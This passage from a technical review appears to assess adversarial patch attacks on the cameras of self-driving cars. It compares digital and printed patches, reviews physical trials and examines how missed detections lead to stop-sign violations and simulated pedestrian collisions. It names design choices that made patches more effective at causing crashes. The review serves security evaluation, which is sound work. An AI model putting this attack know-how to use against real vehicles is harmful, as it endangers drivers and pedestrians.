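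To relight the figure, the program first estimates the scene's overall brightness and colour from the image, then shades each part of the figure's surface according to the direction it faces. The team set the direction of the main light in advance instead of estimating it for each scene, so the bright side of a pedestrian may not face the real sun. In dark scenes, the program also treats compact bright spots, such as street lamps and headlights, as light sources with a position in 3D. Their effect at distance d is proportional to 1 / (1 + (d/r)²), where r sets the range of the light, so a surface at distance r gets half the full strength and one at 3r gets a tenth.

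The team then redesigned the pattern several times, leaving out one part of the method each time. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR). The 84.95% entry matches the paper's figure for YOLOv5 in the Waymo scenes.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 84.95% |
| Without the rule for steady results between frames | 74.52% |
| Without relighting | 71.24% |
| Without the reconstructed scene | 62.09% |
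| Without pedestrian movement | 59.83% |

Movement matters most, which is plausible because a pattern designed for one pose wasn't designed for a swinging arm or a creased shirt. These figures show that a pattern does better in moving, relit, partly hidden scenes if the design process included such scenes. They don't measure realism, since this would hold even if the relighting were wrong in the same way during design and testing.

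### Testing a patch in its own renderer

The comparison with other attacks has the same problem, because all the tests used the MotionPatch renderer. *MotionPatch* reports an average attack success rate of 72.88% across three datasets and three detectors, compared with 43.64% for the best of 14 rivals. In the nuScenes scenes with YOLOv5, the figures were 96.70% and 49.61%. The MotionPatch pattern was developed on thousands of frames with the same kind of blobs, relighting and digital people, while the rivals came from other design processes. The test streets were not used to develop the pattern, but the paper describes only one set of 14 pedestrians, so the same pedestrians may have appeared in both development and testing.

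The amount of clothing each pattern covers may also matter. The MotionPatch pattern covers the torso, sleeves and trousers. Several of the patterns it was compared with began as patches for one part of the body, and if they covered less of the pedestrian in this test, the smaller area would explain some of the difference in results.

Two of the paper's tables are also hard to reconcile. One covers patches designed against the detector under test, and the other covers patches designed against YOLOv5 and then tried on other detectors. MotionPatch has exactly the same scores in both, 68.96% against Faster R-CNN and 79.94% against Deformable DETR, while the rivals' scores differ. T-SEA, a patch from 2023, reached 21.47% when designed for Faster R-CNN and 41.88% when designed for YOLOv5, although a patch normally scores higher on the detector it was designed for. Either the labels are wrong or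 the conditions of the two tests differed, so the exact margins over the rivals deserve little weight.

Printed clothing gives a fairer comparison because the test doesn't use a renderer. The team filmed a person walking and measured the share of frames in which YOLOv5 detected the person, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Printed pattern | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| MotionPatch | 25.4% | 7.5% |
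| Best rival | 55.7% (T-SEA) | Over 20% |
| AdvReal, designed with another 3D renderer | 80.3% | 94.1% |

MotionPatch was also the strongest pattern when printed, so its lead doesn't come only from the choice of renderer. AdvReal's poor results suggest that 3D rendering alone isn't enough to make a pattern work on a real street. The night figures are less certain than the daytime ones because a detector may miss a person in very dark footage whatever they wear, and a rate that counts every frame includes those misses.

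The printed test gives less evidence about whether the renderer predicts the right success rate. YOLOv5 missed the person in 92.5% of daytime frames and 74.6% of night frames, compared with 84.95% in the Waymo scenes. But the streets, people and cameras were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The long-range digital result, where the ASR approached 100% at 25 metres, most needs checking. AdvScene's renderings were already too favourable to the patch beyond 3 metres, and the printed T-shirt in the earlier study became too blurred to work at 7 metres.

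## Printed objects in front of real cameras

Printing a physical patch and recording it with a camera both change its pattern before it reaches the detector. A digitally inserted patch avoids these changes because its image file is added directly to the picture.

### From the file to the detector

The table lists the steps a pattern goes through between its file and the detector. When a patch is inserted into a camera image, the street in that image has already been through every step, but the patch often goes through only the last one.

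| Step | What it does to the pattern | Usual treatment in digital tests |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Shifts colours the printer can't produce | A penalty, during design, for colours far from a standard list |
| Material | Reflects the sky or a lamp, and may bend | Often left out |
| Light | Changes brightness and tint | Random brightness and contrast, or relighting |
| Lens | Blurs fine detail and bends straight lines | Often left out |
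| Exposure | Turns very bright areas plain white | Partly covered by brightness changes |
| Motion | Smears detail in one direction | Often left out |
| Camera processing | Removes noise, sharpens edges, adjusts colours | Random noise at most |
| Compression | Discards fine detail, especially in colour | Often left out |
| Resizing | Averages neighbouring pixels | Included, because the detector resizes the whole picture |

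Glare can greatly reduce a printed patch's contrast. If the white parts of a patch send 80 units of light to the camera and the black parts send 5, the ratio is 16 to 1. A glossy surface that adds 30 units of reflected sky everywhere lowers the ratio to about 3 to 1. REAP's relighting formula could imitate glare that is uniform across the patch, but not a bright streak across half of it.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studies patches on vehicle roofs seen from the air. To measure how one printer changes colours, Shrestha et al. printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average.

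Designing a patch with the duller colours a printer can produce doesn't necessarily weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues designed some patches with the printer's measured colours and others with an idealised palette, with all other settings the same. In digital tests, the printable patches did better against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, but worse against two of four object detectors and a model that finds objects from a text description. The other results were too close to tell which patches were better.

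An evaluator can also apply the colour change to the inserted patch. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, trains a small neural network on photographs of a printed colour board to convert file colours into photographed ones. In the paper's example images, this correction makes the inserted patch look more like the printed one. Such a correction is valid only for the printer, camera and lighting that produced the photographs.

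The camera's own software is harder to model. According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), earlier attacks assumed that the optics, sensor and processing would leave the pattern intact. It presents attacks that exploit slight differences in processing to target particular types of camera. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, Wei et al. (2024) designed their patch with a model of this processing, and report that it hid people from detectors when photographed with two cameras and four smartphones. A patch designed without modelling the camera may fail with the camera on a car even if it worked with the phone used to test it.

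### The same patches, inserted and printed

Biton, Shams and colleagues tested the same patches both ways in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (January 2025). They designed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and photographed the objects from half a metre away. They printed the patches on an industrial machine that costs about $35,000, so a cheap printer can't explain the result. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in the five objects.

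| Detector and attack | No patch | Inserted patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The printed patches kept less than a quarter of the effect. For the potted plant, both detectors were slightly more confident with the printed patch than without it.

The same average confidence can correspond to different attack success rates (ASRs). An average of 0.90 could mean ten detections at 0.90, or nine at 1.00 and one complete miss. The paper lists the individual scores, so readers can calculate the ASR at any confidence threshold. At 0.5, the inserted patches hid the object in 2 of the 10 object-detector combinations, and the printed patches hid it in none. At 0.75, the counts were 5 and 1. The printed patches did worse at both thresholds, but the gap was larger at 0.75.

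Biton and colleagues attribute the gap between digital and physical tests to colour changes and noise. They compared digital patches with photographs of the printed versions, taken with three cameras, and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed. They also photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds, and 78.26% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next.

These percentages exaggerate the differences because they count a pixel as different even if it changed by a single brightness level. Most pixels differ even when nothing in the scene has changed, so a figure of 99% is weak evidence of printing errors. The largest change in any pixel averaged 221 levels out of 255 for printing and 75 for noise, but a slight misalignment at the edge between two colours could produce such a jump. The team didn't test how much of the lost effect came from printing and how much from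 noise. Inserting the patches again with their photographed colours would have been a simple way to measure this.

Their solution was to design the patch in front of the camera. They projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it, adjusted the pattern and repeated. In one test, YOLOv3's confidence in a stop sign 1.5 metres away fell to 0, while the printed patch left it at 1.00. But the projector also lit the area around the patch. By the paper's measure of total pixel change, projection altered the pictures about four times as much as the stickers did, so the improvement may come partly from the extra light.

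### A stop sign in front of a small research car

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, tested printed patches with a Quanser QCar, a small vehicle for laboratory research. They first built a training dataset to match the car's camera. They took background pictures with the QCar, removed the lens distortion, pasted in traffic signs from a German dataset and put the distortion back. They also matched each sign to a background of similar brightness.

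The team designed three patches that resemble a peacock, a dog and a bear, and printed each in three sizes. They fixed them to a stop sign in three positions and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds at each of five distances. They used plain white and black squares of the same sizes as controls. The table gives the detector's confidence on the clean sign and the average change caused by the two plain squares and the three adversarial patches.

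| Distance | Clean sign | Large plain | Large adversarial | Small plain | Small adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.25 | −0.35 | +0.01 | −0.18 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The small patches at 0.30 metres are the best evidence that the pattern itself had an effect, because plain squares of that size did nothing. Moving the sign 8 centimetres further away removed the effect. Most of the large patches' effect came from covering the sign, and from 0.45 metres on they did no better than plain squares. Without these controls, the drop of 0.35 would have looked like a much stronger attack.

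D'Urso and colleagues averaged results across the three patch positions in their table. Their graph shows that confidence at a given distance varied with patch size and position, but they give no separate figures for each position. They also report no results for the same patches inserted digitally, so readers can't tell how much of the patches' effect was lost in printing. Part of any loss could come from the change of model, since the team designed the patches on a larger version of the detector than the one on the QCar.

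Tests on a small indoor platform can still provide some evidence about roads, because a sign at a tenth of the size and a tenth of the distance fills the same number of pixels under the pinhole formula. The ink, paper, lens and onboard computer are also real. However, the tests lacked sunlight, motion blur and vibration, and the car stood still throughout.

The test distances are a bigger problem. At 0.30 metres, the large patch alone filled about 14% of the image. To fill that share of a nuScenes image, the patch would have to be about 450 pixels wide, as wide as a whole 0.75-metre stop sign appears from 2.1 metres away. By the same calculation, the test at 0.90 metres corresponds to a real sign at most about 6 metres away, which is too close for a car travelling at 25 mph to stop in time. The weak results at 0.90 metres are therefore the most relevant to driving, although even that test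 was too close to be realistic.

### Sixty patches in ordinary places

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) controlled very little in *APRICOT*. They gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. The resulting public dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each 10 inches across. In about a quarter of the photographs, the patch isn't flat.

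These patches make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a person. The team counted a patch as successful when the detector reported any object at the patch's position with a confidence above 0.3, and noted separately whether the object's label was the intended one. For comparison, they inserted each patch into 15 ordinary photographs. The table gives success rates against the detector each patch was designed for. "Small" means the patch takes up less than 10% of the image.

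| Detector and label | All, inserted | All, printed | Small, inserted | Small, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, intended | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD, intended | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet, intended | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Faster R-CNN, any | 89% | 43% | 80% | 41% |
| SSD, any | 70% | 20% | 53% | 14% |
| RetinaNet, any | 78% | 29% | 61% | 27% |

The first two columns compare patches of different sizes, so the much lower success of printed patches can't be attributed to printing alone. The inserted patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Among small patches, most of the gap for the intended label disappears, and printed patches did better than inserted ones against Faster R-CNN. In the nine photographs where a Faster R-CNN patch covered 10% to 20% of the image, it worked every time, compared with 64% for inserted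 patches of that size. Nine photographs are too few to establish a rate, but these results don't suggest that the printed patch is weak.

A large gap remains when any label counts. Size may explain some of this too, since even the small inserted patches were usually larger than the photographed ones. The any-label rates also have no control, such as a square of random colours. That might have had a similar effect, since square patches often made the detectors report a kite, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect this was because of the bright colours.

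The dataset from *Segment and Complete* (2021) would allow a better comparison because three annotators traced the exact outline of each patch. An evaluator could use these outlines to draw the original digital patch over the printed one in the same photograph, keeping the size, angle and background the same. The bent patches would need a more flexible mapping than a homography.

### From street photographs to a simulator and a poster

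In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested one family of patch attacks in three settings. They inserted patches into street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, put them on billboards in the CARLA simulator, and printed one as a poster. The attacked models label every pixel in an image, and their score is the average overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect.

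The table compares patches designed with and without expectation over transformation (EOT). The Cityscapes patches measure 150 by 300 pixels, and the CARLA results come from the first of three locations.

| Model and setting | Random pattern | Without EOT | With EOT | Designed for that billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet, Cityscapes | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 | – |
| ICNet, CARLA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
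| BiSeNet, Cityscapes | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.45 | – |
| BiSeNet, CARLA | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The patches designed without EOT were the strongest in the photographs but had almost no effect on the billboards. A digital test can therefore rank patches wrongly as well as overstate how well they work. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a similar reversal with printed patches. Strips laid around a car worked best in their digital tests, but a patch on the car's roof worked best outdoors.

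Nesti and colleagues photographed streets in their city from a car, designed a patch on those pictures and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster. They tested the poster only on ICNet, and the main paper shows the result as example images. The poster changed ICNet's labels for the area around it but not for areas far away, and its effect weakened with distance.

The team conclude that the attacks are "notably less effective in the real world". The simulator results support this better than the poster test does, because the team reported no success rate for the poster and it had only a fourteenth of the simulated billboards' area. The difficulties they describe help explain why physical tests are rare. They needed a street corner where the model worked well and few vehicles passed, a large, rigid, high-resolution print, and weather that stayed the same.

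### A claim of strong transfer

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that printed patches from its attack, AdvAD, "consistently" achieve high success rates despite changes in viewpoint and lighting.

The patch's digital results are solid. On COCO photographs, SSD, a detector not used to design the patch, had an mAP of 32.1 with the patch, compared with 52.1 with a white square and 56.2 with random noise.

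The physical evidence for AdvAD consists of example pictures. The paper doesn't state how many photographs the team took, from what distances, or how often the attack worked. In one of the two tests, the researchers printed whole pictures that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests the effects of printing and photography, but not a patch on a real vehicle at a distance. The examples show that AdvAD can work when printed, but not that it loses less effectiveness than the patches in the 2025 study did.

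Failed physical tests may also go unpublished. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) held their patches up to a camera to test them on detectors the patches weren't designed for. They write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". Few researchers disclose such omissions, so published success rates for printed patches are probably too high on average.

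### What a fair comparison needs

Published success rates for inserted and printed patches often can't be compared. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports rates of up to 82.28% for inserted patches and 65% for printed ones, but the first is for the YOLOv7 detector and the second for YOLOv3-tiny. The 17-point difference could come from the printing, the detector or both.

In a fair comparison, only how the patch is applied changes. The evaluator marks camera positions across the system-critical range and takes two photographs from each, one of the clean sign and one of the sign with the printed patch. A program then inserts the same patch into a copy of the clean photograph. The same detector processes all three images at the same threshold. If it misses the clean sign at a position, the evaluator excludes that position from both success rates. Another photograph, showing the sign with a plain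 or random patch of the same size, serves as a control.

Shrestha and colleagues photographed each scene with and without the patch from the same position, seconds apart, so the light and exposure barely changed. Bagley and colleagues placed a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures to show each patch in exactly the same place, along with a black screen and random noise. At distances from 2 to 9 metres, all the designed patches tended to weaken as distance increased, with some erratic exceptions. A screen is useful for comparing patches, but it doesn't test the effects of printing them with ink on paper.

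The evaluator should then check whether the inserted and printed patches succeed at the same positions, which AdvScene's published averages don't reveal. In an invented example with 20 positions, the inserted patch works at 16 and the printed one at 13:

| | Printed patch works | Printed patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserted patch works** | 12 | 4 |
| **Inserted patch fails** | 1 | 3 |

The inserted and printed patches give the same result at 15 of 20 positions (75%). If the results were independent, patches with these success rates would still agree 59% of the time, so the insertion has some predictive value.

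### How much a small trial can show

Twenty photographs leave a lot of uncertainty. For a success rate p measured on n photographs, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With 13 successes in 20, p is 0.65 and the interval runs from 43% to 82%. The inserted patch's rate of 80% lies inside it, so we can't tell from this trial whether printing weakened the patch or left it just as strong. With 130 successes in 200, the interval would narrow to 58–71%.

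If a patch never works, the upper limit is easier to calculate. When the true success rate is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

Shrestha and colleagues applied this formula to their tests of a printed patch on two die-cast model vehicles. In all 21 usable pairs of photographs, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the patch. The patch's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, so these results don't prove the simulation wrong.

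Both formulas assume the photographs are independent, but several pictures from one camera position, or 200 frames from one drive, tend to give the same result. The 21 pairs came from only seven positions. If each position counted as a single trial, the upper limit would rise to 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 12% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs.

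## From missed detections to driving errors

An attack success rate (ASR) is normally a component-level result, meaning it describes the output of one model. A system-level result describes what the vehicle does, such as running a stop sign. Missed detections may not change how the car drives, because software between the detector and the brakes combines detections from many frames.

### Tracks and deadlines

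As long as a tracker keeps a track for a sign, it predicts the sign's position from earlier frames, so the planner still accounts for the sign when the detector misses it.

To make a car run a stop sign, a patch has to keep the tracker from starting a track, or make it delete one, before the car comes within its minimum braking distance of the sign.

Suppose a car is travelling towards a sign at 35 mph with a camera that records 20 frames per second. Its tracker uses the settings in Baidu's Apollo software, starting a track after 4 detections and deleting it after 6 misses. Braking at 6.0 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so the camera records about 31 frames as the car goes from 45 metres to 20 metres from the sign. If the detector misses the sign in the first 25 frames and finds it in every frame after that, the ASR over the 31 frames is 81%. But the track starts when the car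 is still about 22 metres away, so the car can stop in time.

### Real detection rates in a simulated car

Before designing SysAdv, Wang and colleagues tested whether existing attacks could make a car run a stop sign. They used detection rates at different distances, measured from their roadside videos of printed signs with patterns from RP2, FTE and SIB, a 2019 attack.

They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator. The car had a tracker based on a Kalman filter (a standard way to predict motion from noisy measurements), a planner from Apollo, and the kind of speed controller used in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The simulator supplied the sign's true position in every frame, and a program randomly dropped some of these detections. If a patch had hidden the sign in 60% of the frames filmed at the car's current distance, the program dropped the detection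 60% of the time. Because the detection rates come from a real camera, it hardly matters how realistic the simulator's graphics are.

The five attack-detector pairs had overall attack success rates of 5% to 71%, but none caused a violation in 10 runs at each of three speeds, 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common on roads with stop signs. The patches worked mostly when the car was far from the sign. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Four detections in a row are then likely, and the car brakes.

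Some of these zeros are less informative than others. SIB hardly affected Faster R-CNN in the first place, with an ASR of 5.2%. The paper's first results table also lists no violations for clean signs, but a later table omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph because it covers only cases where the car always stopped at clean signs.

### What realistic sizes and distances added

SysAdv makes two changes to how an attack samples sign sizes. It uses realistic proportions and stays within the system-critical range. Wang and colleagues designed patches with each change alone and with both, printed and filmed them, and ran the simulator again. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

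| Attack, detector and speed | Original | Realistic proportions only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |
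| Average | 0% | 20% | 28% | 72% |

Together, the two changes raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average, while one alone added 20 and the other 28. Much of the effect of the single changes comes from YOLOv2, the oldest of these detectors. Without YOLOv2, the averages are 6%, 14% and 66%, which makes the combination look even more important.

The 10% entry comes from a patch with an extra design rule against abrupt colour changes. A version without that rule caused no violations at 25 mph, because YOLOv5 detected the sign in about 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. With the same detection rates and the same overall ASR of 62%, that version made the car run the sign in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph. The only differences were the car's speed and, as a result, the distance at which it had to start braking.

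With only ten runs per setting, the violation rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 28% for 0 violations in 10 runs, and 49% to 94% for 8 in 10. The increase from 0% to 100% is still clear. But every run of a patch reused the same detection rates measured from film, so the variation between runs doesn't reflect changes in weather, camera or print.

The team also tested FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with six combinations of tracker and braking settings. On average, the original patch caused violations in 18% of runs and the SysAdv patch in 98%. The original patch caused none when the car braked at 6.0 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. The finding that older attacks don't affect driving therefore depends partly on the car braking hard.

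The results for gentle braking are hard to interpret. A car limited to 3.4 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, but YOLOv5 never detected the sign with the original patch from more than 35 metres away. Such a car should have run the sign every time, so the simulated car probably braked harder than the stated limit. A car that kept to the limit would often run a clean sign too, since YOLOv5 seldom detected one from that far away. The paper gives no clean-sign violation rates for these settings.

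### Collisions with pedestrians

The pedestrian tests used the detection rates for the digitally inserted T-shirt patches. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original T-shirt attack and then with the SysAdv version.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20%, 50% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0%, 50% | 50%, 100% | 80%, 100% |
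| YOLOv5 | 0%, 70% | 10%, 80% | 60%, 90% |

On average, the collision rate rose from 47% to 82%. The results at 25 mph are the most convincing because the original patches caused few collisions at that speed. This suggests ordinary missed detections caused few as well. At 35 mph, some collisions might have happened without a patch, but Wang and colleagues report no runs without one.

Printing would probably weaken the patches, as it did in the T-shirt study by Xu and colleagues. The simulated car also relied on the camera alone, whereas a car with lidar could use it to check for a pedestrian, as the SysAdv paper acknowledges. The detectors date from 2015 to 2020, so the stop-sign and pedestrian results provide little evidence about current models.

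### Random misses and clustered misses

The simulator chose at random whether the object was detected in each frame, independently of the other frames. With a miss rate of 90%, the chance of 6 misses in a row is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%. The chance of 40 in a row, the most that any tracker in the study required before dropping an object, is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%.

Real misses cluster because neighbouring frames are similar. At 25 mph and 20 frames per second, the car moves 56 centimetres between frames, which makes a sign 25 metres away look only 2% larger. The light and viewing angle barely change either, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. In an extreme case, a patch might hide the sign in every frame on nine drives out of ten and in no frame on the tenth. Its miss rate would also be 90%, but 40 misses in a row would occur on 90% of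 drives.

Clustering can also help the car. With a detection rate of 10% and independent frames, a run of four detections occurs in about 0.3% of 40-frame approaches. If the same number of detections came in a single burst, the tracker would start a track every time. Treating frames as independent therefore underestimates how often the tracker starts and deletes tracks. The SysAdv patches worked mainly by preventing tracks from starting, so their violation rates may be somewhat too high. The original patches often let a track start, so their violation rates of zero may be too low.

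The team could have avoided this problem with its existing videos, which had at least 400 frames for each five-metre stretch. A car at 25 mph records about nine frames over that distance, so the team could have replayed every 44th frame in order, which would have kept the clusters. Another option is to measure how long the object goes undetected. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* does this for a printed patch on a pedestrian, and its patch kept the person undetected for longer than rival patches did in the same set-up.

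### Commercial cars that remember signs

In their later tests of four commercial car models, Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software. They designed RP2, SIB and FTE patches against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested whether the printed patches also fooled the cars. Two of the car models could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed-limit signs. With six patches for each sign type, there were 30 combinations of car model and patch.

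Two combinations succeeded, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. Both involved stop signs and the same car, the only one that could read both types of sign. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for models that the patches weren't designed against, although such rates generally count frames rather than whole approaches to a sign. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE never fooled a car despite having the highest rate, 89.8%, while one RP2 patch worked in all three runs even though that attack had the lowest, 18.9%.

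Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To check, they showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded to the hidden sign every time. In this behavior, which they call spatial memorization, the car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed the spot, while an ordinary tracker discards them within about three seconds.

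With such a memory, a hiding attack fails if the car recognises the sign just once for long enough to store it. This could explain many failed attacks, but it fits the results for individual cars poorly. All six patches failed on the one model that didn't keep the sign in memory, and the only model that any patch fooled was one that did keep signs in memory. At least for the model without this memory, the patches probably failed because they didn't fool its detector for long enough, or at all.

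The low test speed also gave the cars more time to recognise the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. An attack counted as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have. A person was driving, so the tests don't show whether any of the cars would have failed to stop by itself.

### Scores that account for memory

Few researchers can borrow four cars, so Wang and colleagues proposed two scores that need only frame-by-frame results. They divide the distance d over which a detector can find a clean sign into n equal stretches, with an ASR of f<sub>i</sub> in stretch i. The car drives at speed v and must see a sign for a time t to store it. It covers vt metres in that time and so gets d/(vt) chances. The score for hiding a sign is

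SysHA = Π<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub><sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

and the score for an appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that isn't there, is

SysAA = 1 − Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − f<sub>i</sub>)<sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

Suppose the car gets five chances. A hiding attack with an 80% success rate on each chance succeeds overall 33% of the time, because it has to work on all five. An appearing attack has to work only once, so it succeeds overall 67% of the time with a success rate of just 20% on each chance.

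The team applied the hiding score to printed stop signs filmed within 30 metres. The last row gives the three attacks' results, averaged over six detectors the attacks weren't designed for.

| Attack and detector | Average ASR | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Unlike the plain average, SysHA doesn't make a patch seem more effective when the footage includes distances at which the detector can't find even a clean sign. At those distances f<sub>i</sub> is 100%, so it multiplies the score by 1 and leaves it unchanged.

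The score depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the car companies knows. For a patch with an ASR of 90% at every distance up to 30 metres and a car travelling at 25 mph, SysHA is 75% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, but about 0.4% if it needs only one frame (0.05 seconds). The experiments with hidden signs showed only that one second is enough, and the published scores average over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. For a single detector, though, two patches rank the same for any t, because t changes only the power to which both products are raised.

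Multiplying the rates also assumes that the misses are independent. If a patch that has already hidden the sign is more likely to keep hiding it, SysHA is too low.

By these scores, fake signs are more dangerous than hidden ones. SIB's hiding attack had a SysHA of 45.1% against the detector it was designed for and 12.4% against others, while its appearing attack had a SysAA of 87.6% and 64.2%, respectively. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters from an image-generating model that detectors mistake for traffic signs, for example because of a painted ghost. Filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres, the printed posters worked in 83.3% of frames overall, but the fake stop sign worked in only 47.8% at night. The paper infers from the frame results that a car with spatial memory would still register the fake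 sign every time. This holds only if a short run of false detections is enough for the car to store the sign.

### Stopping a small car

Laboratory cars can run a stop sign without endangering anyone. In *RACF*, Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026) drove a small Quanser QCar 2 towards stop signs and switched on a patch once the detector had found the sign reliably. The table shows how the outcome depended on how long detection was interrupted.

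| Patch active for | Frames without a detection | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

The car braked after accumulating enough detections, so even occasional detections could make it stop. It stopped in every run when the patch covered 30% or 60% of the sign, because the detector still found the sign occasionally, though with lower confidence. When the patch covered 90% or all of the sign, the car always failed to stop. This is direct evidence that the length of a gap in detection affects driving.

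The experiment by Tsai and colleagues is much weaker evidence about adversarial patterns, because a plain sheet over 90% of a sign would probably hide it too, and they report no such control. They call the patch physical, but they describe overlaying it on the detected sign for a randomly chosen time, which suggests that software drew it into the live video.

In the main trials, the patch stayed on for half a second to three seconds. The car stopped correctly at 5 of 30 signs, compared with all 30 without the patch. Stopping too late counted as a failure, so the car may have stopped late at some of the other 25. A correction program that compared the camera's distance estimate with lidar raised the number of correct stops to 24.

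### Cars that follow the road from images

Steering also tolerates lost frames fairly well. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested a small robot car whose model picks a point on the road ahead and steers towards it. Most of their attacks altered data inside the car's software, and none used printed patches. When one attack skipped frames at random until the frame rate had dropped by 75%, the average steering deviation was 0.083 on the car's internal scale, compared with 0.018 in normal driving. Projecting false lane lines onto the track raised the deviation to 0.274 with no loss of frames. A persistent false image therefore changed the steering much more than missing frames did. The study did not measure whether the car left its lane.

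Some larger driving models also turn images straight into a planned path. They produce no separate list of detected objects, so they have no tracker to store earlier detections. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked two such models in the CARLA simulator, using a car driving ahead of the victim with a screen on its rear. The attacking car monitored the victim through a rear camera and changed the pattern on the screen whenever the victim drifted from the intended route. The attack led each model to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes.

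The team then displayed patches on a phone screen in front of a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car instructed to go straight. In one setting, its average steering angle was −20.5° (left) with the "left" patch, −5.3° with the "straight" patch and +13.1° with the "right" patch. In another, the "right" patch produced +10.0° and the "straight" patch +0.2°. Without a patch, the averages were +1.4° and +0.3°. The "straight" patch is a useful control because it shows that a bright screen alone didn't cause the turns. However, the paper gives results for only one patch sequence in each setting, and testing a model car in front of a phone is very different from testing a full-size car on a road.

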